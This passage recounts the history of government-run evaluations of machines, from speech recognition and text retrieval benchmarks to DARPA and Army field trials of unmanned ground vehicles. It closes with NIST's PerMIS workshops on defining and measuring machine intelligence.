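Some of these comparisons are rough. The 0.1 percent comes from a single listener, who missed three words out of 2,561. For Resource Management without a grammar, the human figure comes from people listening to different material, nonsense sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive". People could often listen more than once, and the business news figures come from a majority vote of three listeners. But Lippmann chose the best machine for each task, and no single machine could have matched all of those scores.

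The gaps are mostly too large for these problems to explain. The simple human baseline showed funders how far machines lagged behind people, which five years of falling error rates had not. The machine's 17 percent error rate without a grammar also shows how much its good Resource Management score depended on knowing which words could follow which. Lippmann concluded that researchers should work on recognising the sounds themselves and on spontaneous speech.

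Machines eventually caught up with people on this kind of test. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), by Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft, reported an error rate of 5.8 percent on the Switchboard part of a test NIST used in 2000, compared with 5.9 percent for professional transcribers.

### Other fields take up the format

The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) tested whether programs could extract facts from text. A US Navy laboratory organised the first in 1987. According to Grishman and Sundheim's *Message Understanding Conference-6* (1996), each group chose its own output format and nobody formally scored the results. Later conferences scored recall, the share of the correct items that a program finds, and precision, the share of its answers that are correct. In 1995 the best program at finding names and similar expressions had 96 percent recall and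 97 percent precision, but the best at working out who had taken or left which company post had 47 percent recall and 70 percent precision. A sponsor who saw only the name-finding scores could have overestimated how well programs read news.

NIST and DARPA started the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992 to test document search. Nobody could check hundreds of thousands of documents against every query, so NIST pooled the highest-ranked documents from the competing systems and had assessors judge only those. The organisers treated everything outside the pool as irrelevant, which could penalise a new method that found relevant documents all the others had missed. NIST estimates that search effectiveness roughly doubled in the first six years.

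TREC is also one of the few government tests with a study of its economic value. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), a study for NIST, estimated that each dollar NIST and its partners spent brought American researchers between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits. It also attributed about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009 to TREC. Much of the evidence came from people in the field, who had to judge how search would have developed without TREC. The estimate supports the view that the programme paid for itself, but TREC's share of the improvement in web search is much less certain.

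An Army-run face recognition programme called FERET began in 1993, and NIST later took over the testing. The key measure was how often a system rejected the right person when its threshold let through one impostor in a thousand. *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Results* (Phillips et al., 2007) reports that this rate fell from 79 percent in 1993 to 1 percent in 2006. Part of the gain came from better cameras and more controlled images rather than from better algorithms.

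Japan's NTCIR project applied the TREC format to Japanese and other Asian languages, and to searches where the query and the documents were in different languages. Twenty-eight groups from six countries took part in its first round, in 1998 and 1999.

### The charge of narrowing research

Supporters of the common task method credit it with much of the progress in speech and language technology. In 2020 AAAI, the main American AI society, published *Human Language Technology*, by the linguist Mark Liberman and Wayne. It lists the method as one cause of the advances, along with ambitious numerical goals and steady funding over several years. Liberman has also argued that shared data and scoring let newcomers join a field easily and helped researchers learn from one another. Wayne was not a neutral judge of his own programme. Computers were also becoming more powerful and data sets larger during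 the same period, so the falling error rates cannot show how much the method contributed.

Church has defended Wayne's work but worried about its success. Church and Hestness think evaluation is clearly better than what came before Wayne, when researchers often settled disagreements by deferring to the most senior person in the room. But they fear that evaluation can decline into "mindless metrics". Evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s and standard ten years later. Church had wanted a place for data-driven work alongside everything else, but found that there was "no longer much room for anything else".

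Koch and Peterson make the broader charge that benchmarking replaced the usual ways scientists judge one another's work with predictive accuracy on tasks that outsiders had chosen. Scientists ordinarily judge work over years and by several standards, including whether it explains anything. Once publication depended on beating the best score, the safest course was to take the leading method and improve it slightly. After 2012 that method was deep learning, the training of large neural networks, whose accuracy improved reliably with more data and computing power. They call the result a monoculture, productive but energy-intensive and hard to explain. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes a symbiosis in which benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and opaque neural networks were hard to judge in any other way.

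Koch and Peterson base their argument on estimated publication rates for different machine learning methods from 1993 to 2018. Work on deep learning rose sharply from 2013, while work on the alternatives stayed flat and so shrank as a share of a growing field. The alternatives may have lost share because they were worse or because researchers were avoiding risk, and publication counts can't distinguish between the two. The timing also suggests that the tests weren't the only cause, because benchmarking coexisted with decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks for about 25 years after 1987. Koch and Peterson recognise this, and explain the later narrowing partly by cheap graphics processors, huge data sets and the growing power of companies such as Google and Facebook.

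Defenders reply that benchmarks have helped unpopular ideas win acceptance. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' opinions, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning once carried a stigma, and says it took striking results on ImageNet, a familiar image-recognition benchmark, to change minds. Hidden Markov models had a similar history. According to Makhoul, linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". This is a strong reply to the claim that scoring favours whatever is already popular, but it doesn't help ideas whose merits aren't scored, such as needing little data or being easy to understand.

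Another defence of benchmarks is that they worked. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* observes that researchers put their test sets on the internet, against all statistical advice, and concludes, "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Critics question how well they worked. *Position* (2026), which argues that ideas should count for more than small gains in score, cites research showing that the choice of test set or random variation between training runs can decide which model appears better. The concerns about public test sets and unreliable rankings apply less to Pallett's tests than to public leaderboards, since his group supplied fresh recordings and checked whether differences in score were statistically significant. The charge that benchmarks narrow research applies to both, because a secret test can still reward only one thing.

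### Why the tests lasted

A DARPA manager could run the tests cheaply and explain the results to a superior. Contractors got recordings that few could have afforded to make, and a chance to prove themselves against rivals. Groups without DARPA money also found the tests worthwhile, and by 1993 volunteers were coming from Canada, France, Germany and Britain. Developers could also challenge the scoring. In the 1992 air-travel test they sent in 146 requests for corrections, many of them duplicates, and the adjudicators accepted about two thirds. The appeals exposed careless errors in the reference answers but also gave participants a reason to trust the final scores.

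The format outlasted the individual tests. NIST's *Benchmark Tests* lists a broadcast news series that ran only from 1996 to 1999. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* describes its successor, which covered news, telephone calls and meetings from 2002 to 2009. In 2020 NIST ran an open speech test for languages with little training data, a smaller version of one it was already running for an intelligence research programme. Most of these series depended on a sponsor that wanted a particular technology, and stopped when the sponsor's priorities changed. Companies meanwhile took over much of the field's agenda, and Church told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters."

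That claim was too broad for retrieval and face recognition. TREC and NTCIR were still running in 2026, with new tasks replacing old ones. NIST also continued to test face recognition on images that developers never see. Developers can now submit software throughout the year instead of waiting for an occasional competition, and governments and other buyers use the published rankings to choose products. NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation programme also uses blind data.

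## Field tests of unmanned ground vehicles, 1985–2008

NIST could send every speech contractor the same recordings, but terrain cannot be distributed that way. A vehicle may cross a hillside successfully because of its wheels, dry weather or the choice of route. The American agencies that funded unmanned ground vehicles took about twenty years to separate these causes. They started with demonstrations on routes that suited the machine and ended with tests of identical robots on courses that the developers had not seen.

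### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) had eight wheels, a video camera, a laser scanner and a fibreglass shelter full of computers. It was part of Strategic Computing, the agency's large computing programme of the 1980s. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, won support in Washington by naming specific applications for the research. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, thought naming them was somewhat futile because nobody could predict how the technology would develop.

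The ALV had a timetable of demonstrations. *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) gives the milestones set for the contractor, Martin Marietta. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) gives the results.

| Year | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1 km of road at 5 km/h in May, 5 km at 10 km/h in November | 1 km at an average of 3 km/h |
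| 1986 | 20 km of road at 20 km/h, avoiding obstacles | 4 km at 10 km/h |
| 1987 | 10 km across country at 5 km/h | Several kilometres across country at 3.5 to 5 km/h; top speed of 20 km/h on road, avoiding obstacles |

The first demonstration took place outside Denver on May 31, 1985, before 80 military and academic officials. Lockheed Martin, Martin Marietta's successor, gives the vehicle's speed as 3 miles per hour, which would have met the target. The rules were lenient, requiring the vehicle to steer by its camera for only three quarters of the distance and allowing it to follow a stored map of the track whenever it lost sight of the road.

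The project ran roughly a year behind its milestones for road driving. In August 1987 the ALV made the first cross-country drive by a vehicle relying on its own sensors, and over the following year it steered around scrub oaks, gullies and rock outcrops. It completed about 75 percent of its runs. A person in a pickup truck drove the course at 10 km/h, two to three times as fast as the ALV.

The 75 percent figure applies only to routes the team chose. The vehicle could not reliably detect anything less than 2 or 3 feet high, so the team avoided routes with smaller obstacles. This was sensible with an expensive prototype, but it excluded the hazards most likely to stop the vehicle elsewhere.

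The demonstrations also interfered with the research they were supposed to encourage. Lowrie and colleagues described the ALV as a testbed where universities and companies would try out ideas, and the results would lead naturally into the next demonstration. Roland describes the engineers' fear of failing in public, which worked against this plan. The first road-following program identified the road by its colour, and someone had to retune it by hand for each road and each change in conditions. This tuning would improve the next demonstration but teach the engineers little about a different road.

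Some of the research did reach the vehicle. Its software included Carnegie Mellon University's road-following work, and its cross-country runs relied on a design from Hughes Research Laboratories that linked route planning closely to the sensors. The project ended in 1989. The National Research Council credits it with showing the value of combining slow, deliberate planning with fast reactions, an approach that later vehicles kept. ALVINN, a separate Carnegie Mellon project, reached the planned road speed of 80 km/h in 1991. It used a neural network that learned to steer from examples of a person driving.

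### The Army's Demo III experiments

Three more programmes followed, Demo I, II and III. The Council found that the second and third again used prepared military scenarios, with obstacles the vehicles were known to be able to detect. It warned that the reported speeds did not reflect performance in unknown terrain, and that most experiments in such terrain "remain to be done".

In the 2003 fiscal year the Army Research Laboratory tested Demo III's Experimental Unmanned Vehicle (XUV) much more systematically. The Army wanted a robotic vehicle for its Future Combat Systems programme and had to decide whether the technology was mature enough. Schipani's *An Evaluation of Operator Workload, During Partially-Autonomous Vehicle Operations* describes three rounds of tests, in open desert in Utah and then in woods and a built-up area in Pennsylvania. Military experts from outside the project laid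 out the courses. Each site had an easier and a harder course, called Gold and Black in open country and Clean and Rubble in town.

The XUV weighed 3,500 pounds. Its operator followed in a Humvee, and a crew in a second Humvee stayed between them, ready to stop the robot. The operator loaded a start and an end point, then intervened only if one of about 15 defined conditions arose. For example, the software requested help if the vehicle had backed up three times and still had no workable route. The operator could then drive it by joystick, using pictures from its cameras.

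The testers varied four factors together, giving 24 combinations: the difficulty of the course, the length of the mission (500, 1,000 or 2,000 metres outside town), the speed limit, and whether the robot was in sight of the Humvee. With this factorial design, every run gives information about all four factors, and testers can also see whether one factor changes the effect of another, such as whether speed matters more on difficult courses.

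The vehicles could not switch courses after every run. Bodt and Brodeen, in *Study Design to Assess the Autonomous Mobility of the Experimental Unmanned Vehicle*, planned for each of two vehicles to spend half a day on one course, run six missions, and then change over. Six days of this would give 144 missions, but only 24 half-day sessions. Statisticians call this a split-plot design, and it makes some comparisons firmer than others. If $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between sessions on the same course and $\sigma_m^2$ the variance between missions within a session, the standard error of the difference between the two courses is

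$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma_s^2}{12}+\frac{\sigma_m^2}{72}\right)}$$

because each course gets 12 sessions and 72 missions. If each session has as many fast runs as slow ones, the first term drops out of a comparison between speeds. A wet morning can therefore distort the comparison between courses far more than the one between speeds.

Bodt and Brodeen also wanted soldiers to drive ordinary Humvees around the same courses, as a baseline. They criticised their own plan because the soldiers would drive on a different day from the robot.

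Rain and unexpected snow spoiled one comparison in the Pennsylvania woods. They made the supposedly easier course so slippery that there were more interventions on it than on the harder one.

| Site | Missions completed | Interventions, easier course | Interventions, harder course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah desert | 171 of 177 | 3 | 45 |
| Pennsylvania woods | 155 of 181 | 110 | 67 |
| Pennsylvania town | 264 of 288 | 48 | 58 |

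Schipani took the reversal as an argument for testing outdoors, where such surprises happen. The reversal also shows that experts could not reliably grade a course by looking at it beforehand.

The Army's main result sounded better than these counts. According to an abstract on the website of SPIE, the optics society, the vehicle drove itself for 96 percent of about 560 kilometres and 88 percent of about 100 hours. The percentages differ because getting the vehicle out of trouble was slow. They imply that people controlled it for about 22 kilometres and 12 hours, at under 2 km/h, compared with about 6 km/h when it drove itself. Schipani's counts add up to 331 interventions, or one for every 1.7 kilometres. Schipani wrote that, without help, a stuck vehicle would most likely have meant a failed mission.

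Operators also found it demanding to help the vehicle, rating their mental workload at 6.55 out of 10 while intervening and 1.97 otherwise. Only two people, both civilian technicians, operated the vehicle in the main experiment, so these ratings are weak evidence of how soldiers would cope, especially if they had to manage several robots or other duties.

The lead contractor for Future Combat Systems decided that the navigation system had reached technology readiness level 6, which requires a prototype to work in a relevant environment. The laboratory's paper supported the decision. The three sites and varied conditions are good evidence that the environment was relevant, but level 6 sets no limit on interventions, so the vehicle could reach it while still needing a person close behind.

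The laboratory kept the experimental method and applied it to narrower problems. In September 2007 it worked with NIST to compare eight programs for detecting pedestrians. People walked rehearsed paths while a NIST tracking system recorded their actual positions. Childers, Bodt and colleagues describe another assessment, of route-planning software in February 2008, in *The Impact of Multi-Level Path Planning on Unmanned Ground Vehicle Tactical Behavior*. The laboratory was still running such assessments in 2014.

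### PerceptOR

DARPA was meanwhile running the kind of experiment that the Council had found missing. Its three-year programme, Perception for Off-Road Robotics (PerceptOR), paid several teams to improve off-road navigation and a separate government group to test the results. *The DARPA PerceptOR evaluation experiments* (Krotkov, Fish, Jackel and colleagues, 2007) describes six rounds of testing. The developers could not rehearse and knew little about the courses in advance. The vehicles' operators could not see a course until testing had finished, so they could not steer around obstacles they had spotted beforehand.

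Besides speed, the testers measured how much of the distance a vehicle covered without help, how often it failed and whether it reached its waypoints, according to one team's paper, *Toward Reliable Off Road Autonomous Vehicles Operating in Challenging Environments*. They also measured radio traffic. The amount of data sent to a vehicle is a useful check on claims of autonomy, because an operator who constantly corrects a robot has to keep sending it commands.

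The group logged 296 runs totalling 130 kilometres and 110 hours, an average of about 1.2 km/h. During the programme, emergency stops per kilometre fell by a factor of 22, and the data sent to the vehicles per kilometre by a factor of 46. By the end, the most reliable system typically travelled at 66 centimetres a second (2.4 km/h) in desert and drove itself for 90 percent of the distance.

The XUV's figures look better on both measures, at 5.6 km/h overall and 96 percent, but they are hard to compare with PerceptOR's because the PerceptOR vehicles faced different ground under stricter rules, and no vehicle ran in both sets of tests. The 22-fold improvement within PerceptOR is too large to dismiss, but the courses were spread across the country, so some of the change could have come from differences in the ground rather than the software.

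In *Learning Navigation and Locomotion for Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, a speech given as the programme ended, Jackel said that the vehicles did well in open country, woods and even tall grass, but often got into trouble among thickets and fallen logs. Their software used range measurements to map safe and dangerous ground, but it sometimes missed a ditch or treated tall weeds or a shallow puddle as a deadly obstacle. Programmers dealt with these errors by writing special code for each kind of object they expected. The sensors measured distance only to about 100 feet, so a vehicle could drive into a dead end before detecting it.

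Jackel wanted robots that could learn to recognise a path in an ordinary picture, as his dog seemed to. As evidence that this might work, he showed a video of a toy truck crossing a junk-filled alley in a New Jersey backyard. Net-Scale Technologies had trained the truck on recordings of human steering, and Jackel passed on the researcher's opinion that it steered better than the researcher did. This was a demonstration of the old kind, but LAGR, the programme Jackel created to pursue the idea, tested it far more strictly.

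### LAGR's identical robots

In earlier DARPA programmes, each team built or adapted its own vehicle. That used up research time, and nobody could tell whether the winner had better software or a better vehicle. For LAGR, Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre built a fleet of identical robots, each about the size of a shopping trolley and weighing 100 kilograms. Each robot had two pairs of stereo cameras, a satellite positioning receiver, motion sensors, a bumper and four computers. It was driven and steered by its two front wheels. It could not cross anything solid more than about 5 centimetres high, so the software had to find a way around almost every obstacle.

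The teams had three months to get used to their robots before the monthly tests began, and they watched the tests by video. Jackel and colleagues say that having teams send in software made frequent testing affordable, because it cost less than the old practice of bringing every team and its vehicle to one site.

DARPA changed the course each month so that no team could memorise it. About 70 percent of the tests took place at Fort Belvoir, an Army base in Virginia, and the rest in New Hampshire and Texas. The Texas test dealt with the robots' short range of vision, which Jackel compared to driving in dense fog, according to Scientific American.

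Every robot came with the same baseline program, derived from the PerceptOR software, which had separate modules for measuring distance, detecting obstacles and planning a path. A team could replace one module and leave the rest alone, for example by swapping the hand-written obstacle detector for one that learned from images. If the robot then drove better on the same ground, the new module was the likely reason, so these swaps were the programme's best way to find out what learning contributed.

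In the official tests, the same program supplied the baseline speed for each team's score:

$$R = \frac{v_{\text{team}}}{v_{\text{baseline}}}$$

All eight teams passed the first phase, which required an $R$ of at least 1.1. The target for the second 18-month phase was an $R$ of 3, under tougher conditions.

DARPA needed a relative score because it could not measure how hard a piece of woodland was to cross. In Learning Locomotion, the companion programme with the four-legged robots, the pass marks could be absolute because engineers had built the terrain and knew its exact shape. A robot had to cross obstacles 4.8 centimetres high at 1.2 centimetres a second to reach the second phase, and the later marks rose to a height of 10.8 centimetres and a speed of 7.2 centimetres a second.

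### What the speed ratio could not show

Dividing by the baseline's speed corrects for anything that slows both programs equally, such as a long detour, but not for an obstacle that slows only one of them. Suppose both programs take 100 seconds on an open course, so $R$ is 1. On the next course, the baseline drives into a dead end and takes 300 seconds, while the team's program spots the dead end from a distance and again takes 100. Now $R$ is 3, though the team's software has not changed. A team's average therefore depended partly on how many dead ends DARPA put on its courses. That is acceptable if the aim is to reward long-range vision, as it was here, but an $R$ of 2 does not mean that a robot would go twice as fast as the baseline on every course.

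The robot's top speed of about 3 miles per hour, or 1.3 metres a second, also limited the ratio. If the baseline averaged 0.9 metres a second on an easy course, even a perfect program could score only about 1.5. A score of 3 was possible only where the baseline averaged less than about 0.45 metres a second.

Jackel and colleagues compared LAGR's progress with the Council's finding that off-road speed in complex terrain had only doubled in a decade, and concluded that LAGR had cut the doubling time to less than 36 months. The comparison is weak because the Council was describing much larger vehicles in prepared scenarios, while LAGR's scores came from a slow robot on short courses. The lowest-scoring team had also gained only 20 percent over the baseline in the first phase. The scores are much better evidence for the smaller claim that within 18 months all eight teams had improved on software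 that was state of the art in 2004.

Meeting the pass mark also did not show that learning had made the difference, because DARPA scored the whole program and a team could gain speed with a better hand-written planner. The courses were new each time, but most were at Fort Belvoir, and the teams received full logs of every run. Their software could therefore have become good at driving in the base's woods without becoming equally good in a desert.

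Using the same robot for every team also limited how far the results applied to other vehicles. The ALV's engineers had learned that an obstacle is anything that makes it unsafe for a particular vehicle to continue at a particular speed. A bush or log that stops a 100-kilogram robot may not stop a 3,500-pound one, but the heavier vehicle has less time to react when it is moving fast. LAGR could rank programs for its own small robot, but an Army buyer would have had to test them again on the vehicle it meant to use. The score also did not measure how well a program worked with an operator, carried out a military task or identified objects.

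### What survived

LAGR ended in early 2008, after both of its planned phases. By then many teams' vehicles were driving about three times as fast as the baseline, and some of the teams' software could pick out usable ground up to 100 metres away. Some teams found the monthly tests a distraction from longer-term work. Stanford's team left after the first phase to concentrate on DARPA's prize race for driverless vehicles.

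DARPA had also arranged for the software to be reused. NIST took part in the first phase as an ordinary participant outside the competition, according to its *DARPA Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR) Project (Concluded)*. In the second phase, DARPA suggested that the other teams give NIST their best programs for a combined "best-of" system. The best stereo vision software also went into Crusher, a far larger DARPA vehicle. NREC, the Carnegie Mellon centre that built the robots, reports in *Learning Robots* that 30 are in the field with more than a dozen customers.

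DARPA later returned to a common fleet in RACER, an off-road programme with full-sized vehicles. According to HSToday, teams in one California desert experiment ran their software on 12 vehicles and covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours. The average speed was 10 miles per hour, nearly seven times the typical speed of PerceptOR's most reliable system in desert, though the vehicles and routes were different. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that DARPA has since ended the programme and is passing the technology to the Army, the Marine Corps and private companies.

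## The Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems workshops, from 2000

Speech tests and vehicle trials each measured how well a machine did a particular job. In August 2000, NIST's Intelligent Systems Division invited engineers and scientists to Gaithersburg, Maryland, to look for a more general way to measure machines, covering their intelligence as well as their performance. NIST, DARPA, NASA and the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, sponsored the meeting, according to NIST's *2000 Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS'00) Workshop* (2010). Elena Messina of NIST was the general chair, and Alex Meystel, a researcher in intelligent control, ran the programme. The meeting was the first in a series known as PerMIS.

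Several of the government's largest technology programmes already depended on machines that their managers called intelligent, including the Army's Demo III vehicles, NASA's rovers and the Energy Department's waste-cleanup robots. But Evans and Messina complained in their opening paper that nobody agreed on what "intelligent" meant. Some engineers used it for machines that could learn, others for machines that pursued goals or simply did "the right thing". Even "complexity" meant non-linear behaviour in one discipline and heavy use of computing resources in another. Research teams also built whole systems from scratch, including parts unrelated to their research, when they could have reused the best existing parts.

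Evans and Messina asked attendees whether to test components separately, how to account for a robot's body, whether testbeds encourage developers to game the tests, and whether a measure of intelligence should apply to every field or only to one kind of application.

They partly answered the question about general measures, writing that the technologies and their uses were so varied that "no single overarching and generic intelligence test will suffice". They also advised against spending much time on comparisons with people, because measuring human intelligence was itself controversial. They wrote that users needed practical solutions, "not philosophical ones".

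The participants discussed philosophy anyway. NIST's *Measuring Performance and Intelligence of Intelligent Systems* (2000), the three-day programme, lists a lecture by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman on intentionality in animal brains and a talk on evaluating the IQ of intelligent systems. Hernández-Orallo, who later wrote about the limits of task-based tests, spoke on measuring factors of intelligence by computation. Other sessions were closer to what Evans and Messina wanted. NIST engineers presented a test course for rescue robots, and officials from DARPA, NASA and the Army Research Laboratory joined a panel on what government programmes needed.

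### Albus's definition

Meystel had drafted a white paper for the participants, NIST's *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy*, and more than 20 other people edited it or added to it. They adopted a definition that James Albus, a NIST engineer, had published in 1991. Intelligence, he wrote, is "an ability of a system to act appropriately in an uncertain environment". An action is appropriate if it increases the probability of success, and success means achieving subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal. In symbols, an action $a$ is appropriate if

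$$P(\text{success} \mid a) > P(\text{success} \mid a_0)$$

where $a_0$ is whatever the machine would otherwise have done.

This applies equally to a robot, a factory or an animal, and a tester can use it without deciding whether the machine thinks as a person does. Since it refers to a probability, the tester has to run the machine repeatedly, because a single success could be luck.

But Albus did not specify $a_0$, so the definition is very easy to satisfy. A thermostat that turns on the heating on a cold night makes a warm room more likely than if it had done nothing. One correspondent told Meystel that calling a thermostat intelligent was as counterintuitive as calling a rock conscious. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University replied that "intelligent" was acceptable for the thermostat's behaviour, but that claiming it had a mind was much more problematic. The exchange appears in *The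 Preliminary Discussions*, which collects e-mails from a discussion among the workshop's advisers that Meystel moderated between March and July 2000.

Two other advisers disagreed about the role of uncertainty. Dimitar Filev of Ford thought the kind of uncertainty mattered. Ordinary control methods can handle small errors in a known system, so they have a basic level of intelligence by Albus's definition, but handling a drastic change in the surroundings requires much more intelligence. John Laird, an AI researcher, thought the definition should not mention uncertainty, since chess has none and still requires intelligence.

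### The vector of intelligence

Meystel proposed to measure a machine in two ways. Its *vector of performance* would list the outputs its specification called for, such as the temperature of a room, and the tester would check how well they fell within the required ranges. Its *vector of intelligence* would list the internal properties that helped it succeed. Control engineers already compared performance with specifications for individual subsystems, but Meystel acknowledged that nobody had thought much about combining those results for a whole machine.

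The white paper gave an example of the vector of intelligence with 25 coordinates, lettered *a* to *y*. The first eight concerned memory and knowledge, such as how far back the memory reached, how many objects it could hold and how densely it linked them. The next four included planning horizon and response time, and another four described how finely the machine analysed what it sensed. The remaining nine included the accuracy of the variables, the frequency of sampling and the cost of solving the problem.

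Some of these coordinates, such as the number of variables in a problem, describe the task more than the machine that has to solve it. A higher value is also not always better. Meystel pointed out that too many links between memories could slow a machine down, so he added the ability to choose the best depth of association as a separate coordinate. Testers would need another test to measure that ability.

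Ranking machines would be difficult even if every coordinate had a unit and a preferred direction. One machine is clearly more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well on all 25. Suppose that the coordinates are independent, that there are no ties, and that each machine is equally likely to be ahead on any of them. The probability that either machine is ahead on all 25 is

$$2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{25} = \frac{1}{16{,}777{,}216}$$

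Real coordinates would be correlated, so clear wins would be more common than this, but most comparisons would probably still require a judgement about which coordinates matter more. Larry Reeker of NIST suggested a way to make that judgement, by multiplying the machine's vector by another that represents the needs of the application. If $x_k$ is the machine's value on coordinate $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight that the application gives it, the score is

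$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{25} w_k x_k$$

This produces a ranking, but the weights for clearing mines would differ from those for cooling a hotel. The score would therefore show which machine suited a particular job, but Meystel wanted to judge intelligence separately from any job.

### Measuring three of the coordinates

Response time is the easiest of the 25 to measure from outside. A tester can put an obstacle in front of a robot and time its reaction. The result depends on the speed of the computer and the brakes as well as the quality of the software, so a fair comparison of two programs would need the same obstacle and identical hardware. Speed may also have little to do with intelligence. Thomas Whalen, one of the advisers, looked up "intelligent" in a thesaurus and found that only three of its 16 synonyms involved quick wits. He added that when a machine can do a task at all, it almost always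 does it faster than a person.

Planning horizon, or how far ahead the machine plans, can also be measured, though less easily. A tester could build a course that forks, with a dead end on one branch, and give the robot a map so that the range of its cameras does not matter. The tester could move the dead end farther away between runs and record the distance at which the robot's success rate falls to 75 percent, halfway between a perfect score and the 50 percent expected from guessing. This would measure only an effective horizon, because a robot with a good rule of thumb might choose correctly without planning.

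Comparing horizons across different kinds of machine is a bigger problem. A vehicle's horizon may be 100 metres and a chess program's ten moves, and metres can't be converted into moves. The white paper also called for a separate horizon at each level of resolution. One vehicle might have a coarse plan for the next kilometre and a detailed one for the next five metres, while another might have only one plan, so a tester wouldn't know which horizons to compare.

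The number of levels of resolution is also a coordinate, but observers cannot determine it from behaviour alone. Two vehicles could drive identically even if one used two maps of different scales and the other used five. Someone would have to inspect the software, as Paul Davis, another adviser, suggested when he proposed studying the "anatomy" of a machine. But it is unclear how to count the levels in a program that does not organise its knowledge this way. Even where an inspector can count them, more levels need not mean more intelligence, since the white paper noted that recognition may be more efficient at a single level.

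This coordinate reflected Meystel's theory that intelligent systems represent the world at several scales at once. John Cherniavsky of the National Science Foundation thought the whole list went in the right direction but was "too constrained by existing systems and ways of representing information". A machine built on different principles could have scored badly only because it lacked the parts the list covered.

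### The hotel air conditioner

The white paper's main example was a hotel air-conditioning system. The simplest version keeps temperature and humidity within fixed limits. A more ambitious version learns what guests find comfortable by recording when they turn the fan or the cooling on and off. It may find that guests' preferences differ, and its goal is to reduce how often any of them has to adjust the settings. The owner may also want it to use as little energy as possible while keeping complaints below a set level.

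Meystel admitted that an "obtuse" device might do the basic job better than the clever one, which might start changing the humidity or looking for patterns in the guests' behaviour when the guests only wanted a steady temperature. Suppose the specification is 20 to 22 degrees. A thermostat keeps the room in that range 99 percent of the time, while a learning system does so 95 percent of the time because it sometimes experiments. The thermostat has the better vector of performance, although the learning system would score higher on many coordinates of intelligence.

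If the owner instead asks for few complaints from a changing set of guests, the learning system may win. The white paper therefore recommended simple devices for jobs that a buyer can specify completely, and intelligent systems for jobs where some important variables emerge only during use. This suggests a way to measure intelligence through performance after all. A tester could keep some conditions secret, vary them, and measure each machine's average performance. The result would depend on which conditions the tester chose, but the tester would not have to count anything inside the machine.

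Whalen liked the idea of a system that tried to reduce the need for human help, and he based two definitions on it. In his definitions, a machine is autonomous if it is likely to face circumstances in which nobody can predict what it will do, and intelligent if people can be reasonably confident that its unpredictable actions will tend towards the goals they built it for. His proposal was clearer than most of the others about what would count against it. An opponent could disprove the claim of autonomy by predicting everything the machine did, or the claim of intelligence by catching it doing something stupid.

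Counting interventions also has a weakness, because a guest who cannot find the controls, or has given up on them, doesn't intervene either. The owner would need to count complaints as well.

### Rival views of intelligence

Meystel found three views of intelligence among his advisers and asked them to choose one. Intelligence could mean success in achieving goals, as Albus held. It could mean that a system sustained itself by continually sensing the world, deciding and acting. Or it could mean the ability to infer and learn, whether or not the system succeeded at anything.

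Freeman preferred the self-sustaining view because it came closest to how animals work, though he thought it neglected how they build up knowledge over a lifetime. He ranked Albus's view next, provided the machine set its own subgoals and judged its own success. He put inference and learning last because any good adaptive control system would qualify. Laird's view was close to Albus's but emphasized knowledge. He wrote that a system that lacks knowledge is ignorant, while one that has knowledge but fails to use it is stupid. These differences affect how to test a machine. Albus's view requires setting it a task, Laird's also requires finding out what it already knows, and the self-sustaining view requires leaving it running on its own for some time.

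The sharpest disagreement was over whether to look for a general measure. Cherniavsky preferred limited tests such as TREC and DARPA's speech evaluations, and he warned that some researchers considered the search for measures of machine intelligence doomed. Meystel had studied the TREC results and called them great work. But he could not learn from them whether a search program's components for grouping information or recognising patterns would also be useful in a self-driving vehicle, and he complained that he therefore had to invent such components again.

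Meystel was addressing a real problem, since a score on one task is a poor guide to performance on another. His solution assumed that all intelligence relies on the same few operations, including searching, focusing attention, grouping things and ranking the results. He drew a comparison with machine tools, for which engineers forty years earlier had designed separate controls for each machine, until a standard computer could run them all. He expected a standard "box" of intelligence to serve many robots in the same way if a translator converted each field's problems into a common language.

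The other advisers gave Meystel good reasons for doubt. Whalen pointed out that many people are superb at these operations in one field and mediocre in another, and he suspected that machines would also need different designs for different fields. Davis cited an extensive psychological literature supporting multiple kinds of intelligence, an idea that Meystel had dismissed as a prejudice. Davis also observed that quantum mechanics is fundamental but of little help to an engineer working on a larger scale. When Freeman challenged Meystel to apply his operations to harder problems, such as separating a figure from an unknown background, Meystel described steps that a program might follow but offered no test results.

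Freeman also rejected the idea of measuring intelligence directly. "We don't measure intelligence; we infer it from measurements of performance," he wrote. He proposed benchmarks of increasing difficulty in detecting explosives by smell, foraging for fuel and following spoken or written instructions. On each benchmark $n$, a machine's intelligence would be its performance divided by the cost of building it in time and money:

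$$VI_n = \frac{VP_n}{VC_n}$$

He wanted to penalise designs that resembled using a machine gun to kill a fly. But by this formula, a $30 controller that scores 90 is about 91 times as intelligent as a $3,000 one that scores 99. The ratio measures value for money, which a government buyer needs to know, but it is a strange definition of intelligence. Freeman's graded benchmarks were a better idea, because they would show where each machine began to fail.

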